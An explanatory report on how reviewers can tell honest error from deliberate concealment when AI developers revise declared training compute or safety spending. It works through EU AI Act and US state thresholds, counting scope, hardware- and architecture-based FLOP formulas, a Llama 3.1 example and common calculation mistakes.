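# Honest error and concealment in AI developers' declared compute and safety spending

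## What developers declare and how a declared figure can be wrong

Companies that build large AI models report two figures that matter to regulators, investors and the public: the amount of computation used to train a model, and the money, staff or computing capacity spent on making their systems safe. Outsiders can rarely measure either one. When a company revises a figure, a reviewer has to work out whether the earlier number came from a different definition, a fair estimate, careless work or deliberate misstatement.

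In a hypothetical case, a developer tells the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, that its new model took 8.0 × 10^24 operations to train. Later it revises the figure to 1.07 × 10^25, an increase of about a third. The revised figure is above 10^25 operations, the threshold at which EU law presumes that a model belongs to the class with "systemic risk", and the developer takes on extra duties. The AI Office cannot tell from the two figures alone why the first was lower.

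### What the figures count

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations that a developer uses to train a model. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

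Cluster logs and cloud bills are usually in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, however much computation it performs. To convert GPU-hours into FLOP, a developer multiplies them by the chip's theoretical peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that peak that the training run reached. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour. At that rate, 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 5.6 million GPU-hours. A developer can also estimate the total without chip records, from the size of the model and of its training data.

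Both methods leave open which work belongs in the total. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. They leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's wider count covers all the computation meant to improve the model before release, including the generation of synthetic data.

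Safety spending has no common unit. One company may report it in dollars, another as a number of staff, and a third as a share of its computing capacity. A company can announce that a tenth of its compute goes to safety without defining safety work or stating its total compute.

### Who receives the figures, and what depends on them

Lawmakers chose training compute as a trigger because it is a rough guide to what a model can do and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outside experts could verify the number, and that compute rises with cost, so a threshold mainly affects the companies with the most resources. They also concede that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened, as developers get more out of synthetic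 data and out of computation when the model is used.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission must amend that figure when technical progress makes it necessary, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows it unchanged as of 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Training on this scale takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, so a developer will often know beforehand that its model will cross the threshold. If the invented developer's true total was 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP,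 its two weeks may have run out before it declared the lower number.

The notification must include information showing that the model crossed the threshold. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model on other grounds, so a compute figure below 10^25 does not guarantee that a model stays out of the systemic-risk class. Providers of models in that class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

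Providers of general-purpose models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold must also document their compute. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the computing resources used in training, and the Commission may set calculation methods to make it comparable and verifiable. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the criteria for a general-purpose model as 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A provider that puts its model between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP sends no systemic-risk notification, and so implicitly declares that its compute is below the threshold. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models, but confidentiality rules cover the documentation behind it.

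The AI Office has had formal powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that failing to give accurate information in reply to a request can itself lead to a fine. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14,110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023, and President Trump later revoked the order. State laws have since adopted compute thresholds. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer of such a model must make a basic set of disclosures.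 A "large" frontier developer, one whose annual gross revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $500 million, must do considerably more, such as publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois followed this pattern closely, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the three laws as nearly identical. New York did so by replacing the first version of its law through amendments that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The start dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

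| Law | Compute threshold | Further trigger | Position in October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Designation by the Commission | In force; AI Office enforcement since 2 August 2026 | European Commission; Wilson Sonsini |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | In force | AGORA |
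| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

The hypothetical model's 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP is only about a tenth of the American threshold, so the revision changes the developer's legal position in Europe but not in any of the three states.

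The state laws also differ from the EU's in what a developer must report. California's transparency report must include details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments, but it need not include a compute figure. The developer determines whether it is above 10^26, and a reviewer may see only the resulting classification, not the number behind it. The Californian legislature evidently saw this difficulty, since it requires the state's Department of Technology, when reviewing the definitions each year, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify them.

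### Safety spending is a voluntary figure

None of these four laws explicitly requires a developer to declare what it spends on safety. The EU provisions on notification and documentation concern the model. California requires a large developer to report the steps it has taken under its own framework, with no mention of their cost, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes similar requirements for Illinois. Illinois is also the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but the auditor examines compliance with the Act, which sets no safety budget.

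New York could require compute or spending figures from large frontier developers by regulation, without a new statute. These developers must file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, owners and contacts, along with any other information that the responsible office within the Department of Financial Services requires.

Companies currently publish safety-spending figures voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing capacity. These figures could still fall under laws in California and New York that prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But no regulator has defined what a safety-spending figure should include, which makes it harder to show that one is false.

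### What a developer could gain

Developers' clearest incentive is to understate compute. In the EU, a developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP avoids the presumption of systemic risk and the work that follows from it. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence also keeps its exemption from part of the documentation duties, which it would lose if the model were classed as a systemic risk. Understating helps most near the threshold. A developer at 10^24 FLOP has no need to do it, and one at 10^27 would have to hide 99% of its computation.

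A company that appears to have trained a strong model cheaply looks efficient to investors and customers, and it can report a low cost by leaving out failed runs, staff or earlier research. Under New York's original law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a developer would have counted as large if its total compute costs passed $100 million and one frontier model alone had cost over $5 million. The law now uses revenue instead, so an understated training cost no longer affects who counts as large, although it can still mislead investors.

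Developers may be tempted to overstate safety spending, since a high figure helps their reputation with the public, recruits and the officials who write their rules. The three motives can also conflict. A developer that understates its total compute makes the same amount of safety compute look like a larger share, while one that wants to impress investors with its scale has a reason to overstate total compute and risk extra regulatory duties.

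All of this is inference from the rules and from ordinary commercial interest. A reviewer can use it to decide where to look first, but a developer with a strong motive may still have made a simple mistake.

### Four explanations for one wrong figure

The gap in the invented case is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and at least four different histories could produce it.

The developer may have first counted only the final pre-training run and later added fine-tuning and synthetic data. This is a scope change, and each total may be accurate for what it covers. But the EU AI Act requires the wider total, so the first figure was still the wrong one to give the AI Office.

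Alternatively, the developer may have given its first figure before the run finished, expecting 40% utilisation, and the logs later recorded 53.5%. With the same number of GPU-hours, the total rises from 8.0 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25. If 40% was a sensible assumption given what the developer knew then, the first figure was a reasonable estimate that proved wrong, and the revised figure is a new estimate.

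A negligent misstatement is an honest error, because the developer believed its figure, but one that reasonable care would have prevented. For example, an engineer might leave a cluster of chips that did a quarter of the work out of the spreadsheet, and nobody might compare the total with the computing bills.

The same spreadsheet could also result from concealment, which means giving a figure that one knows to be wrong or misleading so that others rely on it. This would be the case if the manager who approved the figure knew about the missing cluster and left it out to keep the model below 10^25.

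Concealment also includes leaving a figure uncorrected after learning that it is wrong. If a developer makes an honest mistake in March, discovers it in April and lets the figure stand until an inspector asks in September, the error is honest until April and concealment after that. Changing the scope of a figure can also be concealment. If the developer's lawyers had told it that the EU count includes synthetic data and it left that data out without saying so, it used the narrower definition to conceal.

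The size of an error is limited evidence of whether it was deliberate. An error far beyond the plausible range of an estimate is unlikely to come from estimation uncertainty alone, but it can still be an honest slip, since an exponent that is off by one makes a figure wrong by a factor of ten. A dishonest developer near a threshold has good reason to keep its misstatement small, because a small one looks like ordinary estimation error. If its true total is 1.07 × 10^25, it needs to remove only about 7% to get under the 10^25 threshold, which is well inside the 30% margin of error that the Commission's guidelines allow for compute estimates. Size also bears on materiality, which is whether the misstatement would change what a reader decides.

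## Settle what the compute figure was meant to count

A reviewer should settle the scope of a compute figure before recalculating it, because two accurate figures for the same model can differ severalfold. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer could accurately report 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the small model alone or 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for both. The second figure is eleven times the first, and only the second exceeds the EU threshold. Checking the smaller figure against the chip logs would confirm it but would not settle whether it should include the larger model's training.

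The reviewer therefore starts by comparing the definition that applied to the figure, given who received it and when, with the list of work the developer actually included. Any difference between them is a scope problem, which better measurement will not remove.

### What the European Commission counts

The most detailed official rules are in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which gives "training compute" two meanings. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it means the wider cumulative training compute. A provider must use the cumulative count to determine its model's class, so it cannot use the narrower count to show that the model is below 10^25 FLOP.

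The cumulative count generally includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning always count because they update parameters. The compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts, including the compute for discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

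Some developers build a model by merging or averaging the weights (parameters) of existing models, or start training from weights they already have. The new model's total should then include the compute used to produce those weights.

The Commission also lists work that a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell from other public data;
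- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave;
- exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments that help the model only through what staff learned from them;
- training the parent model in distillation, the technique of training one model on another's outputs;
- training auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
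- recomputing activations, the intermediate results that a chip discards to save memory and then calculates again.

Under these rules, a discarded sample counts but a discarded experiment does not, and a developer could describe the same batch of rejected text as either. The Commission's reasoning suggests a test based on whether the developer trained on any part of the batch. If it did, the whole batch counts, because the developer needed all of it to make the selection. If it used none of the text and kept only what it learned, it may leave the batch out. In distillation, the provider may omit the compute that trained the parent model, but it must count any compute used to run the parent to generate private training data. If it started from the parent's weights instead of its outputs, the parent's training counts as well.

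The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that their interpretation of the AI Act is not legally binding but will guide enforcement. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer that departs from the guidelines has not automatically broken the law, but it should be able to explain why it chose another count.

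The reviewer also needs the version of the guidelines that applied when the developer gave its figure, because the European Commission may change the list of exclusions as technology develops. The download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and mentions no amendment. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but it describes no change to the counting rules, so those dates are poor evidence of an amendment.

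A developer may also have worked from the draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The draft counted synthetic data without exempting public data. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025), lists that exemption among the clarifications in the final version. A compliance spreadsheet built in May 2025 and never updated could therefore give a different total from one built in August for the same model.

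### How wide the count should be

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a wider count than the Commission adopted. The first of their seven principles is that developers should count all the technical cost and compute they spend developing the final system, including preparing data and training teacher models (their term for the parents in distillation). They exempt the cost of existing open resources obtained for free, and work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data.

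Their other principles concern how regulators should run the system. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact records are unavailable, but they would have to produce an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. Regulators would update their standards regularly and set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can lower one by raising the other. For example, a developer could replace expensive human-written data, which uses no compute, with cheap machine-generated data, which uses a lot.

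| Work | EU cumulative count | Casper and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning done only for safety | Count, since it updates parameters | May leave out |
| Private synthetic data | Count, with discarded samples | Count |
| Open data that the developer itself recently released | May leave out | Regulators may require it |
| Training a teacher model | May leave out | Count |
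| Evaluations | May leave out | Count, unless done only to reduce societal risk |
| Recomputed activations | May leave out | Count |

The main argument for a wide count is that a narrow one lets developers hide compute. The largest gap, shown in the example at the start of this section, is what Casper and colleagues call the "distillation loophole". A developer could put most of its compute into a teacher that it never releases, use less compute to train a student on the teacher's outputs, and declare only the student's compute. Open data creates a smaller gap, because under the EU list a developer can apparently exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data by publishing the data. Casper and colleagues suggest regulators could count resources the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within the previous six months.

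A narrow count is less work for the developer and has clearer boundaries. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounting adds to the regulatory burden and can put sensitive information at risk, and that companies never fully separate their research from the development of one model. If a teacher model has ten students, someone must decide whether to add all of its training compute to each student's count or divide it among them, and reasonable people will disagree about how. A count that includes every evaluation also gives a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less. To avoid this, the Commission excludes all purely diagnostic work, and Casper and colleagues exempt work done only to reduce risk.

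Each approach has a drawback for a reviewer trying to tell error from concealment. With a narrow list, the reviewer can fairly easily show that a required item is missing, but a developer can lawfully shift its work into items the list leaves out. A wide rule makes fewer omissions lawful, but honest developers disagree more often about what belongs in the total, so a missing item is weaker evidence of bad intent.

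The reviewer should consult the final rule itself, as the treatment of distillation shows. Casper and colleagues, writing about the draft guidelines, cite the European Commission as supporting the inclusion of compute used to train teacher models. The draft did count compute used to generate synthetic data and to train models that a developer combines into a new one, but its passage on cumulative compute had no express rule on training a teacher. The final guidelines let developers leave out the teacher's training compute. A reviewer who relied on Casper and colleagues for the EU position would fault a developer for an omission that the Commission allows.

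The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of major AI companies, published its own advice in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum would also exclude open resources and accept reasonable estimates, and it would let a developer leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. On that last point, the Commission's final position is closer to the Forum's than to that of Casper and colleagues.

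### When the developer states what it left out

The best-known dispute over scope concerns a dollar figure, the widely quoted $6 million budget for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model. According to Casper and colleagues, DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling a more powerful model, R1. They object that the budget excludes the compute used to train R1, which made the whole project look far cheaper than it was.

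Their objection is a good reason not to read $6 million as the price of building V3 from nothing, but it does not show that the figure was wrong for the work it covered or that DeepSeek concealed anything. Under the EU rules for compute, a provider could also leave out R1's training, but would have to count the compute used to generate private training data for V3 with R1. The rules do not cover how to calculate a cost in dollars. A reviewer judging whether such a figure misled readers has to check how the developer described it at publication and, separately, how journalists, investors and competitors repeated it, because a developer has not concealed a qualification that a newspaper dropped.

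When a developer states an exclusion plainly beside the number, that is normally good evidence against concealment, since readers learn that something is missing and can ask how large it is. But a developer might put the qualification in a technical paper and then give investors the bare number, knowing that they will take it for the total cost. It might also describe the exclusion too vaguely for anyone to guess its size. For example, "excluding earlier research" is a poor description of leaving out a teacher model that supplied most of the training data, though it would be fair for some small test runs.

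Unlike a newspaper reader, a regulator has asked for a particular count. If the invented developer had told the AI Office that its model took "8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, pre-training only", it would have given the wrong number, but the Office would have known to ask about the rest. The developer could still be in breach of its duty to notify, though a reviewer would have little basis for saying that it hid the remaining compute. If the developer had labelled the same number "cumulative training compute", the statement would be false, and the reviewer would have to find out how it came about.

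### The invented case, item by item

Suppose the developer gives the following breakdown of its revised figure. The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on how well it did.

| Work | FLOP | In the first figure | In the revised figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, with discarded samples | 1.5 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
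| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 |

On these facts, the whole increase comes from a change in scope, and the EU count requires both additions. Neither addition alone would take the model over the threshold. Pre-training plus synthetic data comes to 9.5 × 10^24, and pre-training plus reinforcement learning to 9.2 × 10^24. The reviewer has to examine both additions because the revised total is only 0.7 × 10^24 above the threshold, and a small change in classification could reverse the result.

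If the developer published the synthetic data, it could leave out that item, and the total would fall to 9.2 × 10^24. If the data was private but the developer wrongly counted only the tenth of the samples it kept, it would enter 0.15 × 10^24 instead of 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 9.35 × 10^24. Both totals are below the threshold, but only the first is correct under the guidelines.

The revised figure can also be too high. Suppose that 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP of the amount listed under reinforcement learning went on training a reward model and running evaluations. The developer could leave that out, and the correct total would be 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. A reviewer who assumes that the later, larger number is correct would miss this. But if pre-training began from the weights of an older model that had taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the revised figure would still be too low by that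 amount.

The figure of 8.0 × 10^24 could plausibly have an innocent origin. In its draft, the European Commission expected providers to estimate their pre-training compute before the main run began, and to notify if that estimate alone reached the threshold. A developer following the draft would therefore have first produced a figure for pre-training alone. But the Commission also told providers whose estimate was below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, including after pre-training, in case the cumulative total crossed it. The developer's mistake would have been to treat an early figure as the final one. Whether that was reasonable depends on what it knew at the time.

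### Split the revision into its parts

A single revision can combine several changes, and a developer will naturally mention the most respectable one. The reviewer should therefore divide the difference between the old and new figures into four parts:

- **Scope:** the developer counted different work.
- **Inputs:** it counted the same work with different data, such as a corrected number of GPU-hours or a new value for utilisation.
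- **Method:** it calculated the same work in another way, for instance from chip records where it had previously used the size of the model.
- **Arithmetic:** it corrected a slip, such as a wrong exponent or a row missing from a sum.

To find how much each change contributed to the difference between totals, the reviewer starts from the developer's first worksheet and changes one thing at a time. It makes sense to correct the arithmetic first, while the scope, inputs and method are unchanged. The reviewer then puts in the new inputs, switches to the new method, and finally adds or removes items of work. After each step the reviewer records the total, and the change from the previous total is the amount due to that step.

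The order in which changes are counted can affect how much of a revision is attributed to each. If the number of GPU-hours rises by 10% and utilisation also rises by 10%, the total rises by 21%, and the extra 1% comes from the two changes combined. No single order is correct, but the reviewer should use the same one for every revision so that neither side can choose the order that suits it.

In the case above, pre-training is 8.0 × 10^24 in both worksheets, so scope explains the whole increase of 2.7 × 10^24 and the other parts of the split are zero. Now suppose the developer gives the same explanation, that it "added synthetic data and reinforcement learning", but its revised worksheet has 8.8 × 10^24 for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for synthetic data and 0.4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is again 1.07 × 10^25.

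| Part of the revision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Inputs, method or arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Total increase | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |

In the second version, the developer's explanation is true but covers only about 70% of the increase. The remaining 0.8 × 10^24 comes from a higher figure for pre-training, which the first declaration supposedly covered in full. Without that revision, the developer could have added both missing items and still declared a total below 10^25, because the model exceeds that threshold by only 0.7 × 10^24. The developer may have found more GPU-hours in its logs, replaced an assumed utilisation with a measured one, or restored a missing row. The reviewer has to recalculate the pre-training figure to find out which.

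## Recalculate the compute and its margin of error

The pre-training figure in the invented case is 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP in one worksheet and 8.8 × 10^24 in the other. A reviewer can check the figure in two ways, from chip use or from the size of the model and its training data. The two methods use mostly different inputs, so a mistake in one calculation often does not affect the other.

### The two formulas

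The European Commission's guidelines give the hardware-based formula as

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation as a fraction. A developer whose records are in GPU-hours multiplies them by 3,600 to get N × L. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

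For dense language models, the architecture-based formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. According to Erben and colleagues, the six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

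P has to be the number of parameters active for each token, which is all of them in a dense model but only some in a mixture-of-experts model. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts parameters this way in its compute estimates.

With the chip speed and 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the invented developer's 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP takes 5.56 million GPU-hours. The developer could raise its figure to 8.8 × 10^24 by reporting 10% more GPU-hours or 44% utilisation, and the hardware formula alone cannot show whether either change is right. The architecture formula uses neither GPU-hours nor utilisation. For a dense model with 110 billion parameters trained on 13.3 trillion tokens, it gives 8.8 × 10^24, which supports the revision. With 100 billion parameters it gives 8.0 × 10^24, and the developer would have to explain why it raised the figure.

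Both formulas are approximations, though, so a difference as small as 10% is hard to settle with them. A real training run shows roughly how closely they agree.

### A real run: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is an old disclosure, but few developers have published as many of the inputs for a compute estimate. The paper describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and measured utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the configuration. A blog summary by aniketmi gives the paper's token count as 15.6 trillion. Meta's model card, which Nvidia reproduces, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for this model. An Nvidia benchmarking guide puts the chip's peak speed at 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used.

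| Estimate | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10^25 |
| Architecture-based, with more detail | Erben and colleagues' figure | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, 38% utilisation | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.38 | 4.17 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, 41% utilisation | As above, × 0.41 | 4.50 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, 43% utilisation | As above, × 0.43 | 4.72 × 10^25 |

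The simple architecture formula reproduces Meta's compute figure. The hardware estimate is 19% higher when it assumes 41% utilisation, which Meta measured with 16,384 chips on texts of ordinary length.

Part of the gap is computation that the simple formula leaves out. A language model's attention layers relate each token to the others in the text, and the compute this takes per token grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that about 5% of the training used very long texts, and their total was about 6% above the simple formula's. They recommend a more detailed formula for a model trained mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The Commission's guidelines give little warning of this, because practically every language model passes their test for when the simple formula applies, which compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the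 text length in tokens.

Lost time may explain the rest. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went on useful training. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, and it came to 10%, the hardware estimate at 41% utilisation falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the detailed architecture figure. The match may be luck, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced Llama 3's utilisation by only about 1%. The GPU-hours on the model card may also include some fine-tuning, which the 15.6 trillion pre-training tokens exclude.

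None of this changes the model's classification, because every estimate in the table is about four times the EU threshold and well under half the American one. For a model near 10^25 FLOP, the same 19% gap could decide which rules apply.

### Common mistakes and their sizes

Many honest mistakes in these formulas change the result by a recognisable ratio. Before asking for an explanation, the reviewer should divide the larger figure by the smaller and check whether the answer is one of these ratios.

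| Mistake | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Using a chip's "sparse" peak speed instead of its dense one | Doubles it |
| Entering all 600 billion parameters of a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active per token | Multiplies it by 15 |
| Applying 40% utilisation to reinforcement learning that ran at 5% to 20% | Multiplies it by 2 to 8 |
| Using the factor of six for fine-tuning that leaves most parameters fixed | Multiplies it by up to 1.5 |
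| Counting a dataset once when the model went through it 164 times | Divides it by 164 |
| Forgetting to convert hours into seconds | Divides it by 3,600 |

Chip makers advertise the sparse speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training does not work this way. Using the sparse peak for H doubles the result only if utilisation was measured against the dense peak. Running at 20% of the sparse peak is the same real speed as running at 40% of the dense peak, so a developer that measured 20% of the sparse peak gets the right answer by multiplying by the sparse peak. The reviewer can avoid the problem by asking for the speed each chip achieved. Meta gives 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s for its main configuration, and that one number replaces both H and U.

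Number formats cause a similar error. The H100's peak in the 8-bit format FP8 is 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit peak. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. A developer that measures utilisation against the FP8 peak and then multiplies by the 16-bit peak will declare half its true compute.

Counting a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters instead of its active ones can alone move it across the EU threshold. With 15 trillion training tokens, 40 billion active parameters give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while 600 billion total parameters give 5.4 × 10^25. The mistake is easy to make from the guidelines, which limit the formula to dense models in one sentence and define P as the total number of parameters in the next.

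The Commission gives a worked example for repeated data. An unnamed model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion and the compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer that entered the size of the dataset as D would get less than 10^21 FLOP.

The range for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% utilisation, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute of AI models from public information. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less fully. In the first version of the invented case, reinforcement learning accounts for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer assumed 40% utilisation but the true value was 10%, the correct amount would be 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would fall from 1.07 ×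 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

Fine-tuning can also need fewer operations per token than pre-training. According to Erben and colleagues, each parameter that the developer keeps fixed takes about four operations per token instead of six, because the computer does not have to calculate changes to it.

People with no motive to mislead make this kind of mistake in public. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 39.3 million GPU-hours and 16.55 trillion tokens. The first number is the total for three Llama models, 27% more than the largest alone took. The second is the recommended number of tokens that Meta calculated from early experiments, 6% more than it used. In the same disclosure, Meta counted interruptions over 54 days. Someone who took that for the length of the whole run would multiply it by 16,384 chips and get 21.2 million GPU-hours, which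 is 31% too low.

A familiar ratio only suggests which input may be wrong. To test this, the reviewer puts the suspected wrong input back into the formula and checks whether the result matches the original figure to the last digit.

### The EU's 30% margin

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider may choose any estimation method as long as the result is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore covers 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which includes the 10^25 threshold, as does the range around any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. The margin does not change the threshold, so a developer whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 cannot treat its model as exempt on the grounds that the true total might be 30% lower.

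In the invented case, the declared 8.0 × 10^24 plus 30% is 1.04 × 10^25, so the revised figure of 1.07 × 10^25 is just outside the margin. It would have been inside if the developer had first declared 8.3 × 10^24. It would be strange to treat the two declarations very differently, and the words "best judgement" mean that the reviewer does not have to.

Under the Commission's guidelines, whether an estimate complies depends on what the provider believed when it reported, and why. A provider that had good reason to expect 40% utilisation and then achieved 53.5% can miss the 30% margin and still have followed the guidelines. Another provider might report 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP after its logs have already shown 1.07 × 10^25. Its report plus 30% is 1.1 × 10^25, so the true total is within the margin, but the reported figure was not its best judgement. The Commission allows the margin because precise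 estimates can be hard to obtain, for instance before training is complete. A 30% error is harder to excuse once the run is over and the provider has its records.

Missing work, such as the two items left out in the first version of the invented case, is separate from measurement error, since leaving out an item that the guidelines require has little to do with the difficulty of measuring it. A developer could argue that the "overall" margin in the guidelines might cover omissions too, but that argument seems weak.

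The Commission also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The reviewer should ask for this document first. If a note written before the run explains that the developer assumed 40% because its previous model had reached 39%, the reviewer can check the claim against the previous model. Without such a note, the developer has fallen short of what the Commission expects, but it may still have estimated the figure honestly.

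### When the two methods disagree

Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68, across 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's data. They also cite earlier research that found a difference of at most a factor of 2, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. A twofold gap is therefore normal for an outsider working from incomplete information. A developer with its own records should do much better, as Meta's 19% suggests, and should be able to explain a twofold gap.

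They also propose treating a gap of more than tenfold between a provider's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This benchmark is their own and is not in the Commission's guidelines. It would catch a gross inconsistency but not the 7% understatement that would bring the invented model under the threshold.

A ratio between 2 and 10 is hard to interpret on its own. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on training families of language models, includes a table of other developers' models that lists Qwen2.5-32B with 32 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens and 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. The simple formula gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same inputs, which is 3.7 times less and below the EU threshold instead of above it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gap is 5.7 times. The table's figures for the OLMo-2 models exceed the simple formula by only 13% to 27%, so attention is unlikely to explain the Qwen figures.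 The Qwen figures may include other work, or someone may have made a mistake. Because they come from a third party, the gap is not evidence that Qwen's developer misreported anything.

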